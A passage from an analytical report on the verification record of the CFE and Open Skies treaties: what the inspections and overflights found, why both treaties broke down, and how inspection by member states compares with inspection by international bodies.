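| Russia and Belarus denied inspectors full access to some sites | Inspectors at the sites | Belarus still disagreed with Washington about access in 2010 |

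Only the last of these findings clearly came from inspectors. They may also have noticed the ambulances, or helped other governments make sense of the declarations. But a government could find most of the discrepancies by adding up the figures that members sent one another. Inspections contributed indirectly, because a state that falsified its figures risked inspectors comparing them with the weapons on a base. Azerbaijan and Ukraine both declared their excess weapons openly.

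Some cases were ambiguous. The treaty did not count weapons awaiting export, and the number Ukraine declared as such rose from none in 1992 to more than 700 in 1997. American officials thought this worth watching but saw no sign that Ukraine was using the weapons as a reserve. Belarus put almost 300 tanks in the same category in 1996, then exchanged nearly 150 of them for tanks in active units. Inspectors could count the tanks but could not tell by looking whether Belarus intended to sell them.

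The dispute over access began in the first months of inspections. *Declared Site Access*, from the same history of the American inspections, describes how Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz, an American inspector, argued that Russia was departing from the negotiators' definition of a declared site. He recorded this as an "ambiguity" in his report. The head of an inspection team could decide alone to record an ambiguity, and the head of the escorts could decide how to respond, but neither could settle who was right.

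The United States held that a site extended to its outermost natural or man-made boundaries. At a 2006 review conference, Belarus maintained that the host could draw the boundaries itself. A host with that right could leave a building outside the declared site, and inspectors could then enter it only through a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse. The United States kept pressing Belarus on this without success. Belarus still accepted some inspections. In 2010 it allowed NATO members five within its quota and another five above it that the visitors paid for.

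Both American reports concluded that the violations were not militarily significant to the United States. The U.S. State Department said the same of NATO as a whole, but acknowledged that Armenia's undeclared weapons and Azerbaijan's excess might matter to those two countries, which were in conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. The 250 weapons that Russia sent to Armenia were a tiny fraction of the forces in Europe, but Azerbaijan had good reason to worry about them. A quota designed to detect a threat to a whole alliance may therefore be too small to reassure one neighbour about another.

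After Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, it stopped sending its data and refused every inspection, rejecting 90 notices from the United States and its allies by the end of November 2010. The other members knew about this violation immediately, but to find other violations they had to rely on sources such as the Russian press and the data that Russia still supplied under a separate exchange of military information. American officials concluded from these sources that Russia had moved weapons from two units to Abkhazia and South Ossetia, regions of Georgia that it had recognised as independent states.

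### What the Open Skies flights found

Open Skies members had made more than 1,500 flights by December 2019, a third of them over Russia and Belarus (Graef, 2020, *Goodbye, Open Skies?*). The treaty did not limit weapons, so a photograph of a tank could not show a breach of it, but a government could use the photograph to check a declaration made under another agreement. Members' complaints concerned the flights themselves.

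A state learned that an area was restricted when the host rejected or shortened its route over it. Russia restricted flights over Chechnya in 2002, and members did not resolve the dispute until 2016. That year, the United States opened all its island territories to flights after repeated Russian requests.

Two other restrictions remained in 2020. Since May 2010 Russia had rejected flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and since June 2014 it had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to a length of 500 kilometres.

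The American government accused Russia of violating the treaty with both restrictions, and other members shared its concern. But according to Graef, the restrictions concealed little. From a suitable altitude, panoramic cameras could photograph land beyond the ten-kilometre strip, and the limit over Kaliningrad was only slightly below the distance needed to observe the whole territory.

### Reassurance and undetected violations

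Many inspections and flights served to reassure governments rather than to detect cheating. After Georgia and Russia fought a war in August 2008, Georgia flew over Russia once in 2009 and once in 2010, and Russia flew over Georgia in 2009 and 2011, each time with Britain as a partner. In December 2018, after a clash between Russia and Ukraine in the Kerch Strait, the United States and several European states made a flight over Ukraine outside the quota system to show their support.

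Koulik and Kokoski thought that politicians might value CFE inspections mainly because they convinced voters at home that the treaty could be verified. They suggested that countries could build trust by leaving some of their inspections unused, but each unused inspection reduces the chance of detecting a violation.

Clean inspections are evidence of compliance only to the extent that they would have exposed cheating. Suppose NATO had carried out all 251 inspections it planned for the first 120 days, choosing at random among the 1,507 eastern objects on the 1991 lists, and found nothing wrong. If 16 of those objects had been in violation, the chance of inspectors missing all of them would have been 5%. With only one object in violation, the chance of missing it would have been 83%. The allies did not choose at random, and they visited Russia much more than the smaller countries, so the chance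 of detection was higher in some places and lower in others.

Nobody can make even this calculation for weapons outside the declared sites, because the number of possible hiding places is unknown. The American teams made only one challenge inspection in the first 120 days, and a host that was hiding weapons could have refused it. The low number of violations found is therefore good evidence that most declarations were accurate, but weak evidence that there were no undeclared weapons.

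The inspectors missed at least one serious violation. Russia apparently sent undeclared weapons to Armenia between 1994 and 1996, when members were carrying out hundreds of inspections a year. Fighting had closed parts of the Caucasus to inspectors, which may have made the transfers easier to hide. The other members got the details only after the Russian investigation in 1997.

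## Why both systems broke down

CFE broke down over NATO's enlargement and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and Open Skies broke down over where aircraft could fly and who could see the pictures. Undetected cheating did not end either treaty. Inspection quotas played almost no part in CFE's collapse, but in Open Skies the yearly negotiation over quotas stopped all flights for a year.

### The CFE groups after NATO enlarged

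The CFE treaty fixed its two groups according to the alliances of 1990, but NATO later admitted six members of the eastern group: the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia in 2004. By then 22 of the treaty's 30 members belonged to NATO, but those six were still in the eastern group under the treaty.

NATO's enlargement undermined the weapons ceilings, which allowed each group of states 20,000 tanks. Suppose the six new allies held 6,000 of the eastern group's allowance, an invented figure. Each group's limit would still be 20,000 on paper. But without any state moving a tank or breaking a rule, NATO's members could now have 26,000 between them and the other eight eastern states only 14,000.

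Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also joined NATO in 2004, had no ceilings. Graef notes that they had left the CFE framework when they became independent in 1991.

The inspection quotas held up better. A state's passive quota depended on its own objects of verification, so it stayed the same when the state or its neighbours changed alliances. NATO also adjusted its planning without waiting for a new treaty. In December 2007 its Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC) considered Romania for extra inspections, although Romania was still in the eastern group.

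NATO enlargement upset the CFE treaty's limit of five inspections a year between members of the same group. After Poland joined NATO in 1999, the treaty still grouped it with Russia, so the limit applied to Russian inspections of Poland but not to German ones.

Any one state could claim up to half of the inspections that another state had to accept each year. If Poland had to accept 12, Germany and France could have taken six each and left none for Russia. The clause against using inspections to evade verification covered only inspections between members of the same group. There is no sign that NATO's members tried to use up inspections to block Russia.

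In this example, the limit of five deprived Russia of only one inspection, since the rule of one half would have allowed it six. In a country with a quota of ten or fewer, the limit would have made no difference. The fixed groups therefore damaged the ceilings much more than they damaged the quotas, but Russia's complaint about the groups was well founded, and only a new agreement could resolve it.

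### The flanks and the 1999 adaptation

Russia and Ukraine already had another complaint, about the flank limits. Besides setting overall ceilings, the treaty limited weapons in a series of zones centred on Germany and in a special zone, the flanks, along the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. The flank limits were meant to stop either side from massing forces there for an encircling attack (Simonet, 2025, *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*).

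When the Soviet Union dissolved, these limits cut across the territory of the new states. Russia could not freely station its permitted tanks within its own borders. In May 1996 the members agreed on the Flank Document, which redrew the zone but kept its numerical limits. This gave Russia and Ukraine more freedom in the areas now outside it.

NATO's enlargement required a larger change. In December 1996 NATO decided to invite new members to accession talks, and negotiations to adapt the treaty began early the next year. All 30 treaty members signed the resulting agreement in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) removed the definition of the two groups. Each state would instead have a national ceiling on its own weapons. A state with territory in the treaty area would also have a territorial ceiling on all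 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in that territory, including those of foreign armies.

If Germany had sent 100 tanks to Poland, for example, they would have counted toward both Germany's national ceiling and Poland's territorial ceiling. NATO could therefore have admitted Poland without gaining the right to station unlimited forces there. The agreement made some exceptions, including for peace operations and for weapons in transit for up to 42 days.

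A government could raise its national ceiling if one or more other governments lowered theirs by the same amount. In each five-year period it could add 40 tanks or 20% of its ceiling, whichever was greater, but no more than 150 tanks.

| National ceiling for tanks | 20% of the ceiling | Increase allowed in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 150 |

A larger increase required the consent of every other member, and any of them could object within 60 days of the notice. A government could lower its ceiling at any time, but this alone did not entitle another government to raise its own.

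The adapted treaty would also have strengthened verification. Members would still have inspected one another, but the two groups that divided inspections among their members would no longer have existed. The old limit on inspections within a group would therefore have lost its purpose. NATO's committee could still have coordinated the allies' visits.

The adapted treaty also allowed other European states to join, which gave Russia a way to bring the Baltic states under limits. It met most of Russia's objections to the 1990 treaty but never took effect.

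### The Istanbul commitments

At the Istanbul summit, Russia also made political promises about its troops abroad. It would remove or destroy its treaty-limited weapons in Moldova by the end of 2001 and withdraw its forces by the end of 2002. In Georgia it would reduce its weapons, close two bases, and negotiate the future of two more.

NATO's members refused to ratify the adaptation until Russia kept these promises. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it between 2000 and 2004, though Graef notes that Ukraine never deposited its ratification. Because the NATO states did not ratify it, the old treaty remained in force.

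The allies had a reasonable case for not ratifying the adapted treaty. It allowed a state to keep weapons on another member's territory only with that member's explicit consent or under a UN Security Council resolution. If the allies had ratified it while Russian forces remained in Georgia and Moldova against those governments' wishes, they would have accepted a breach of one of its central rules from the start.

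Russia replied that its promises were political and were not part of the treaty. It also argued that its withdrawal depended on the authorities in breakaway regions, which the Georgian and Moldovan governments did not control. Russia reduced its ammunition stocks in Moldova, and in March 2006 it signed an agreement with Georgia to withdraw its forces. But the disputes over Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Trans-Dniester remained unresolved, so the allies did not ratify.

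Their refusal put pressure on Russia but also prolonged the problems Russia wanted to solve. The fixed groups and flank limits stayed in force, while NATO took in countries outside the treaty. The dispute was over territory and foreign troops, so different inspection quotas would not have settled it.

### From suspension to withdrawal

In June 2007 Russia called for changes on six points at an extraordinary conference of the CFE members. It wanted lower limits on NATO's weapons and at least the provisional application of the adapted treaty. None of the six points won full support. The NATO allies began to prepare a package that would combine progress on ratification with steps on Georgia and Moldova, but before they presented it, President Putin announced in July that Russia would suspend the treaty.

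Russia's suspension of the CFE treaty took effect on 12 December 2007. Russia offered only overall totals of its weapons, as a gesture of goodwill, in place of inspections and detailed data. Graef calls the suspension "legally questionable" in his study of Open Skies.

NATO's members went on applying the treaty to Russia for almost four more years. They could have retaliated at once by withholding their own data and turning away Russian inspectors, but they still hoped to bring Russia back. The war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 halted work on the adapted treaty. In 2010 and 2011, all 30 of the treaty's members and six newer NATO allies held talks. The United States favoured a voluntary exchange of information in the meantime, while Russia wanted a new agreement. The talks failed in May 2011.

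On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop carrying out certain CFE treaty obligations toward Russia, and its allies followed. The United States and its allies continued to apply the treaty to all the other members, including Russia's allies Belarus, Armenia and Kazakhstan. Russia still attended meetings of the Joint Consultative Group (JCG) until March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea.

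After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, more pairs of states stopped applying the CFE treaty to each other. Ukraine effectively stopped implementing it. According to Belarusian lawmakers, Czechia told Belarus in August 2022 that it was suspending its treaty obligations toward Belarus, and Poland did the same in March 2023. Belarus suspended the treaty toward both countries that October. The CFE members had agreed on common rules to avoid 435 separate arrangements, but a state's willingness to admit another's inspectors now depended again on relations between the two.

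Russia gave notice of withdrawal from the CFE treaty on 9 June 2023 and left on 7 November. It objected that new states had joined NATO without any change in the CFE groups, that the allies had failed to ratify the treaty's adaptation, and that some actions, in particular weapons transfers, went against the treaty's aims. Graef thinks the last point probably referred to Ukraine. Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that Finland's admission to NATO and the prospect of American troops there had made it impossible to stay.

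NATO answered that its members could not go on observing a treaty that Russia did not. All of them agreed to suspend it, but on different terms. The United States waited 30 days and Germany 150, while Poland stopped immediately and said it might later withdraw. Turkey stressed that Europe still needed the treaty's principles.

### Restrictions on Open Skies flights

Open Skies gave its quotas to individual states, so NATO's enlargement did not leave countries on outdated lists. Enlargement still affected the flights, because NATO members did not fly over one another. Each time an Open Skies member joined NATO, the other allies had one fewer country to observe, and the new member had one more reason to seek flights over Russia.

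The most damaging disputes were over access to particular areas. Russia restricted flights over Chechnya in 2002, and members did settle that dispute, but it took them 14 years. Russia's restrictions along the Georgian border and over Kaliningrad lasted until the United States and Russia left the Open Skies treaty, though Russia relaxed the Kaliningrad restrictions.

The Open Skies Treaty forbids aircraft to fly within ten kilometres of the border of a state that has not joined it. Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states in 2008 and argued that this rule applied to their borders. In May 2010 it rejected the plan for a joint American and Romanian flight that would have come within ten kilometres of Abkhazia. No other member accepted Russia's argument, because they all considered both regions part of Georgia, which had joined the treaty.

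The dispute over flying above a narrow strip of Russian land was therefore also about who owned the land across the border. Russia would have weakened its claim that Abkhazia was independent if it had allowed the flight, and the other parties would have implicitly recognised that claim if they had accepted the refusal.

In April 2012 Georgia banned all flights over its territory with Russian participation and stopped its own flights over Russia. Spitzer points out that the treaty does not provide for such a partial suspension. In March 2018 Russia offered to open the strip permanently if Georgia accepted Russian flights again, but the two countries did not reach an agreement.

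Russia justified its 500-kilometre limit on flight distance over Kaliningrad by saying that a Polish flight in April 2014, which followed a long zigzag route over the region, had disrupted civilian air traffic. It also argued that the limit did not reduce the number of flights and left enough distance to observe the region. Other members replied that the treaty set maximum distances from each airfield and did not allow a host to add a lower limit for one region.

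In February 2020 Russia let the United States, Estonia and Lithuania fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. In *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Davis suggests that Moscow may have wanted to influence the American debate about leaving. Graef proposed a compromise. An existing rule set special procedures for territories more than 600 kilometres from a country's mainland, and members could have lowered this threshold to include Kaliningrad.

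These disputes show that a quota that sets only the number of visits does not guarantee what inspectors can see. Russia could accept all 42 flights a year and still restrict what their crews saw.

Russia, for its part, accused the United States of refusing access to a Russian An-30B aircraft in 2015, and accused Britain and France of closing their overseas territories to flights. It also objected to minimum altitudes in Britain, Norway and Canada, which it said kept it from using one configuration of its sensors.

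In September 2017 the United States announced countermeasures that would take effect in January 2018. It limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, where the US Pacific Fleet is based, and ended overnight stays by Russian crews at two air bases. The American government said these steps were compatible with the treaty and meant to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia responded by closing some of its airfields to American aircraft.

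In a defence law of August 2018, Congress blocked that year's money for new American aircraft and sensors unless the government certified that the president had imposed countermeasures on Russia. The law also barred spending on American participation in decisions on infrared and radar sensors until Russia complied fully with the treaty. Spitzer thought this could be a problem for Germany, because its new aircraft carried an infrared camera that would need certification. President Trump signed the law but reserved the right to disregard such conditions.

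### Why the flights stopped in 2018

The dispute with Georgia soon stopped quota flights throughout the treaty area. Russia had failed to get a flight over Georgia for 2016 and 2017. In October 2017 it insisted on one for the following year, and Georgia refused to approve any distribution of quotas that included that flight. From 1 January 2018 no member made a quota flight over another, and crews kept in practice with training flights.

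The treaty's fallback rule seems to offer a solution. When a state's flights are in dispute, the rule keeps the previous year's distribution for that state. Georgia would have received flights from the same states as in 2017, which did not include Russia, and the other members could have flown as planned.

Neither Spitzer nor Graef explains why the members did not use this rule. The most likely reason is that they treated the yearly distribution as a single package that the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC) had to decide on. Russia also had little reason to accept the previous year's figures, which gave it nothing in Georgia, and it could withhold its consent to the package.

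The rule also didn't suit the dispute. It was meant for states competing for the same flights, to be used until they agreed how to divide them, but Georgia objected to Russia as a visitor. If members had used the rule every year, Georgia could have kept Russia out permanently by refusing to agree.

An earlier blockage suggests that the members could have avoided the 2018 stoppage under the treaty. According to Spitzer, the OSCC could make no decisions from January 2011 to July 2012 because Greece and Turkey disagreed over whether to put Cyprus's membership application on its agenda. The members would normally have approved the 2012 flights during those months. Yet Graef, writing in 2020, mentions only the 2018 stoppage, so the members must have found a way to fly in 2012 without a formal decision, perhaps by keeping the old distribution.

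The flights resumed after Russia dropped its request. On 22 October 2018 the OSCC approved a slightly modified distribution for 2019. The quota system directly caused the stoppage, though not the dispute behind it. Members negotiated all the flights together, so one flight over Georgia could hold up about a hundred others.

### The American withdrawal

On 21 May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left on 22 November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russian violations and said that Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The United States had reported concerns about Russian compliance since 2005, but it did not formally find Russia in violation in the public versions of its reports until 2018.

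Many allies agreed with the complaints but not with the decision. Twelve European governments said they shared the American concerns about Russia but would continue to implement the treaty. According to Davis, no other member thought Russia's restrictions justified ending the treaty. A group of 16 retired European commanders and defence ministers warned that Russia would still be able to observe American forces in Europe, while the United States would no longer fly over Russia.

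The timing ensured that the United States would be out before the next president took office. The administration also ignored a law that required it to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice. Joe Biden had condemned the withdrawal as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would not rejoin. Rejoining would probably have required a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and the administration did not want to return to a treaty it believed Russia was still violating.

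The quotas did not cause the American withdrawal from Open Skies or make it harder for the other members to continue. On 5 October 2020 the remaining members agreed on a full distribution of flights for 2021, in which Russia moved its flights over the United States to Europe. Graef had estimated that this would affect about six flights a year and would not require amending the treaty. Russia had reached its maximum only over Portugal, Spain and Greece, so it could easily use the flights elsewhere.

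### Russia's demand over the pictures

Open Skies members can obtain the pictures from one another's flights but may not pass them to outsiders. After the United States withdrew, many of the remaining members were still American allies, and Russia feared that NATO governments would share the pictures with the United States anyway.

In 2017, the United States made 16 of the 42 flights over Russia and Belarus. If other NATO members took over those 16 flights after the United States left, Russia and Belarus would still accept 42 flights, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. If the allies secretly shared their pictures, the United States could see as much of Russia as before without opening its own territory.

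In November 2020 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov asked the remaining members to guarantee in writing that they would not give the United States data from flights over Russia, and that they would allow Russian flights over all their territory, including American bases. With both guarantees, Russia would have kept the advantage that the retired commanders had warned about and denied the United States a similar one.

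Russia submitted a draft decision to the OSCC on 11 December 2020, and members planned to discuss it on 25 January. But on 22 December Moscow said it would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the draft in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to continue talks in the OSCC. Russia announced its withdrawal procedure on 15 January 2021 (Graef, *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*), but was still willing to reconsider if the United States agreed to return. After Washington refused, Russia gave formal notice in June and left on 18 December.

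Its concern was reasonable in principle, since nobody could verify a promise not to share the pictures. Officials from both states watched the film being developed, but they could not track every later copy, and digital pictures were even easier to copy unnoticed. Graef suggested that the allies publicly promise not to share data, while acknowledging that other members could not check whether they kept the promise.

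The practical loss to Russia was probably small. American satellites could take pictures at least as good as those from the flights, so Graef thought Moscow cared more about its status relative to the United States than about military secrets. European governments had refused to accept new legal terms within ten days, but they had not refused to protect the data.

Even so, the dispute shows a general weakness of reciprocal inspection when some members are allies. A state that leaves no longer has to admit inspectors, but it may still learn what its allies' inspectors find, so it loses less by leaving than a state without allies would. The states on the other side can fully prevent this only by turning away the allies' inspectors as well, which would end the exchange.

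Russia could benefit from the same weakness. After 2011, Belarus still received CFE data that NATO members no longer sent to Russia, and the treaty's inspection system could not have prevented Belarus from passing the data to Russia. Belarus also stayed in Open Skies after Russia left, and Russia offered to lend it aircraft and sensors.

### What the two commissions could settle

Both the JCG and the OSCC decided by consensus, so a proposal failed if any member objected. Suppose each of the 34 Open Skies members independently had a 1% chance of objecting to the yearly distribution. Nobody would object in 71% of years (0.99³⁴), and flights would stop in about two years out of seven. By 2020 flights had stopped only once, so governments must have objected far less often or settled most objections beforehand.

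The OSCC did much of its work in four informal expert groups on sensors, aircraft certification, notification formats, and rules and procedures. It has adopted more than 90 decisions, according to the OSCE's page on the commission. Members could also change the yearly flights, permitted sensors, data-sharing arrangements and each state's share of the costs without amending the treaty, because Article X of the Treaty on Open Skies expressly excludes such changes from the amendment procedure. This made Open Skies easier to adapt than the CFE treaty, which needed a new agreement and national ratifications to replace its two groups of states.

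Open Skies members settled questions about cameras and altitudes more easily than territorial disputes. Turkey blocked Cyprus's membership because it did not recognise the Cypriot government's sovereignty. After Russia annexed Crimea, it invited other members to fly over the peninsula during missions in Russia. The other members refused because they considered Crimea Ukrainian, so they no longer observed it.

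The need for consensus also let governments tie unrelated disputes together. Russia had refused to pay its share of the JCG's costs after it stopped attending in 2015. When the OSCC needed a new budget without the United States in 2020, Ryabkov linked Russia's consent to the cancellation of that debt. The remaining members had little money at stake, since even Germany, France, Italy and Britain would each have paid less than €17,000 more a year.

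Aircraft certification was subject to a similar veto because every delegation that attended had to sign. When Russia presented two new Tu-214 aircraft in September 2018, all the heads of delegation signed except the American. The United States announced about a week later that it would sign, but did not explain the delay.

The CFE members also used the JCG to discuss compliance and interpretation, but they settled their largest disputes elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out the compromise over the missing Soviet weapons in 1991, and all the members then accepted it in Vienna. They resolved the flank dispute for a time at a review conference. In 2010 the United States and Belarus still disagreed about access to declared sites, though both belonged to the JCG.

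Majority voting would have prevented a single government from blocking the distribution of Open Skies quotas, but it would not have forced Georgia to admit a Russian aircraft. Russia would have had reason to fear majority voting because NATO's members had a large majority, so the veto was probably a condition for its participation.

### Inspections and flights in 2025 and 2026

The CFE treaty still has members but no longer works as an inspection system. By the end of 2023, 19 of the 29 remaining members had formally notified the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's records, that they would suspend it. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Moldova had not publicly announced a general suspension or a withdrawal. Several NATO states planned to apply parts of the treaty with like-minded partners and to conduct inspections outside it to maintain their teams' skills.

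In March 2025 Simonet wrote that the treaty seemed "beyond repair", but he thought its definitions and inspection methods could help monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine. He pointed to a smaller agreement in the former Yugoslavia, modelled on CFE, under which the parties destroyed 6,580 heavy weapons. They held their fourteenth review conference in November 2024.

Open Skies still has 32 members, and some of them still conduct flights. Russia's departure made it difficult to distribute the flights for 2022. In October 2021 some members applied to fly over Russia the following year, although it was about to leave, and Russia refused. By the end of 2021 the members had still not agreed on the 2022 flights. Belarus remained a member but said it would neither make nor accept flights in 2022.

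The treaty's larger problem is that there are few places left to observe. Since Finland and Sweden joined NATO, 28 of the treaty's 32 members have been in the alliance. If those 28 continue not to fly over one another, they can observe only Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine, and much of Ukraine is a war zone. Graef had expected some members to find the flights too expensive without access to Russia. Canada, for example, had conducted more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus.

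Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced three flights over the country in 2026. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* reported that Germany planned to fly its new Airbus in May with guests from Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary. RTV SLON's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* reported that Turkey would provide the aircraft for a June flight with Britain and Slovakia. RTV SLON also reported a Romanian flight planned for September with the Benelux countries, Spain and Portugal. Fourteen NATO members thus planned to share three flights over a small country that had never belonged to either Cold War alliance.

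## How inspection by members compares with inspection by an international body

Russia left both CFE and Open Skies after disputes over territory and alliances, and neither treaty had a central inspectorate. Some other agreements gave outside bodies much more authority, and their record offers some evidence on whether such authority helps. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) compared 19 agreements since the First World War that limited conventional weapons or troops in Europe.

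### Nineteen agreements compared

Lippert measured how much authority each agreement delegated to the body that carried it out. Four of his nine measures concern the body's independence: whether it could change its mandate, make decisions without the members' approval, employ staff who did not answer to governments, and judge compliance itself. Four more cover enforcement, resources, monitoring and on-site inspection. The ninth is whether outside states or organisations took part. All nine count equally, each for up to one point.

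The CFE Treaty scored 0.25 out of nine, all of it for resources, because the Joint Consultative Group (JCG) could hold meetings and coordinate the exchange of information. Its members carried out thousands of on-site inspections, but the treaty scored zero for on-site inspection because the measure covers only inspections by the treaty's own body.

Lippert judged an agreement's success mainly by whether its members went to war over the issue it was meant to settle, and by how long it lasted. An agreement that is still in force, or that lasted until the rivalry ended, generally counts as a full success. One that lasted more than 25 years, or that ended some years before a conflict, counts as a partial success. One that ended within ten years because its members fought over that issue counts as a failure. By these criteria, he found nine full successes, six partial successes and four failures.

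| Agreement | Delegation score (out of 9) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo military agreement, 1999 | 7 | Success |
| Georgia ceasefire plan, 2008 | 6.5 | Success |
| Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, 2014–15 | 6.5 | Failure |
| Belfast Agreement, 1998 | 6.25 | Success |
| Balkan arms control agreement, 1996 | 5 | Success |
| Åland Islands convention, 1921 | 1 | Success |
| CFE, 1990 | 0.25 | Partial success |
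| INF Treaty, 1987 | 0.25 | Partial success |
| London naval treaties, 1930 and 1936 | 0 | Failure |

Across all 19 agreements, the link between delegation and success is weak. Lippert reports an r² of 0.12, so delegation accounts for about 12% of the variation in success. In his conclusion he calls 0.12 the correlation coefficient, but his scores give 0.35. With only 19 cases, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven.

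The presence of an international organisation has a closer link with success. Lippert counts ten agreements that gave an organisation a substantial role. His totals imply this division:

| | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an international organisation | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Without one | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If organisations made no difference, seven or more of the nine full successes would fall in the top row by chance about one time in 20. Outside states also took part in eight of the nine full successes. Lippert suggests that these states give a government more to lose if it breaks an agreement. A government that doesn't mind losing a rival's trust may still hesitate to offend a third country whose support it wants.

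### Why the link may not be causal

The organisations in Lippert's study did very different jobs, and few resembled the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Five of the seven successes that involved an organisation date from after 1945. In Kosovo the organisation was NATO, which had just defeated Yugoslavia and had the right to use force if Yugoslavia broke the terms. The European Union's monitors in Georgia work mostly in territory that Georgia controls. The Western European Union's arms agency inspected allies, especially West Germany, and the commissions under the Belfast Agreement dealt with Northern Ireland. Only the Balkan agreement resembled CFE in limiting the heavy weapons of several rival states.

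The Minsk agreements had one of the best-equipped monitoring bodies in the study. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent a mission to Ukraine with about 1,300 staff, its own drones and an average budget of more than €70 million a year. According to Lippert, the mission issued over 2,500 reports, but it was unarmed and could not make either side let it in. There were at least 1.4 million violations from 2015 to 2019. The mission ended in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and refused to extend the mandate.

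Without Minsk, the r² for the remaining 18 agreements would be 0.27 instead of 0.12. The Georgia and Minsk ceasefires had the same delegation score and both involved Russia, but Georgia's has held and Minsk's collapsed. Russia already controlled the parts of Georgia it wanted, which may explain the difference better than the monitoring does.

The link could also be misleading because delegation has tended to rise since 1918, and newer agreements have had fewer years in which to fail. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since governments that already intend to keep an agreement have less to fear from giving an outside body power over them. The nine measures also overlap. An inspectorate needs staff, money and permission to monitor, so the decision to create one adds points on several measures.

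Lippert assigned the scores himself, and some could easily have been different. CFE is rated a partial success in the main comparison but scores zero for success later in the same work. An appendix labels the Lausanne agreements of 1923 unsuccessful, while the main table gives them the highest score. The label is probably a mistake, since the text beside it describes states respecting the agreements. *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* acknowledges in its opening chapter that some cases fall into grey areas.

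A related article, *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024), compared 22 agreements to find which combinations of conditions led to success. The conditions included delegation, limits on national forces, demilitarised areas and rivalry between great powers. No single condition was necessary for success. CFE was grouped with the INF Treaty and two naval treaties of the 1930s, which all limited the forces of rival great powers and delegated little. None of these four treaties was a full success.

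That pattern suggests that CFE might have done better with a stronger body, but no agreement in the set tests this. The only ones that combined great-power rivalry, national limits and high delegation were the peace terms that the victors of the two world wars imposed on defeated states. Rival great powers have never agreed in peacetime to limit their armies and let an international body inspect them.

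### What the treaties provide for

Three short analyses from Uppsala University compare a wider range of arms control treaties, including nuclear ones. They came out of a two-day online research sprint with about 60 participants in April 2026, and they use a database of 99 verification mechanisms from treaties dated 1959 to 2015. The analyses count provisions in the treaty texts but do not measure how often states used them or whether they exposed cheating.

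Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, sorted the mechanisms by who carries out the inspection. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Who inspects | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 of 61 (95%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| An international body | 3 of 61 (5%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, see the same figures as a strong precedent for international inspectors in treaties with many members. International bodies are almost ten times as common in those treaties as in bilateral ones. But members inspect one another under just over half of the multilateral mechanisms, so the figures support the CFE approach almost as strongly.

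Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but nine of the 13 that allow challenge inspections. This means that 43% of the mechanisms run by international bodies allow a challenge, compared with 5% of those run by the parties. Governments may find it easier to open an undeclared site to international staff than to a rival's officers. Governments may also be more willing to accept a right of challenge if they expect nobody to use it.

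The counts may mislead even as descriptions of the treaty texts. One pair of governments could write several mechanisms into the same treaty, so the 61 bilateral mechanisms do not represent 61 independent decisions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that only bilateral treaties contain clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as satellites. But CFE had such a clause and 30 members, so the database must have missed the clause or classified the treaty differently.

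*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the sprint, scores treaties out of 100 for the intensity of their verification. Open Skies scored 36.47, and START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, scored 58.69. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which the IAEA carried out inspections, scored 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82.

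The team chose the score's weights, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, followed by how automatically inspections start and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors gets less weight, so the score cannot show whether independent inspectors do better. The score also fits Open Skies poorly, because that treaty limited no weapons whose life inspectors could follow. And because the score is based on the treaty's text, it does not count the more than 1,500 flights made under it.

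### Quotas under a central inspectorate

A treaty with a central inspectorate can still have passive quotas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its own inspectors, who visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. Its staff choose which plants to inspect, but the Chemical Weapons Convention caps the number of plant inspections in each country, according to an OPCW note on the selection method (2011). The treaty does not need active quotas, because its members do not compete to carry out the inspections.

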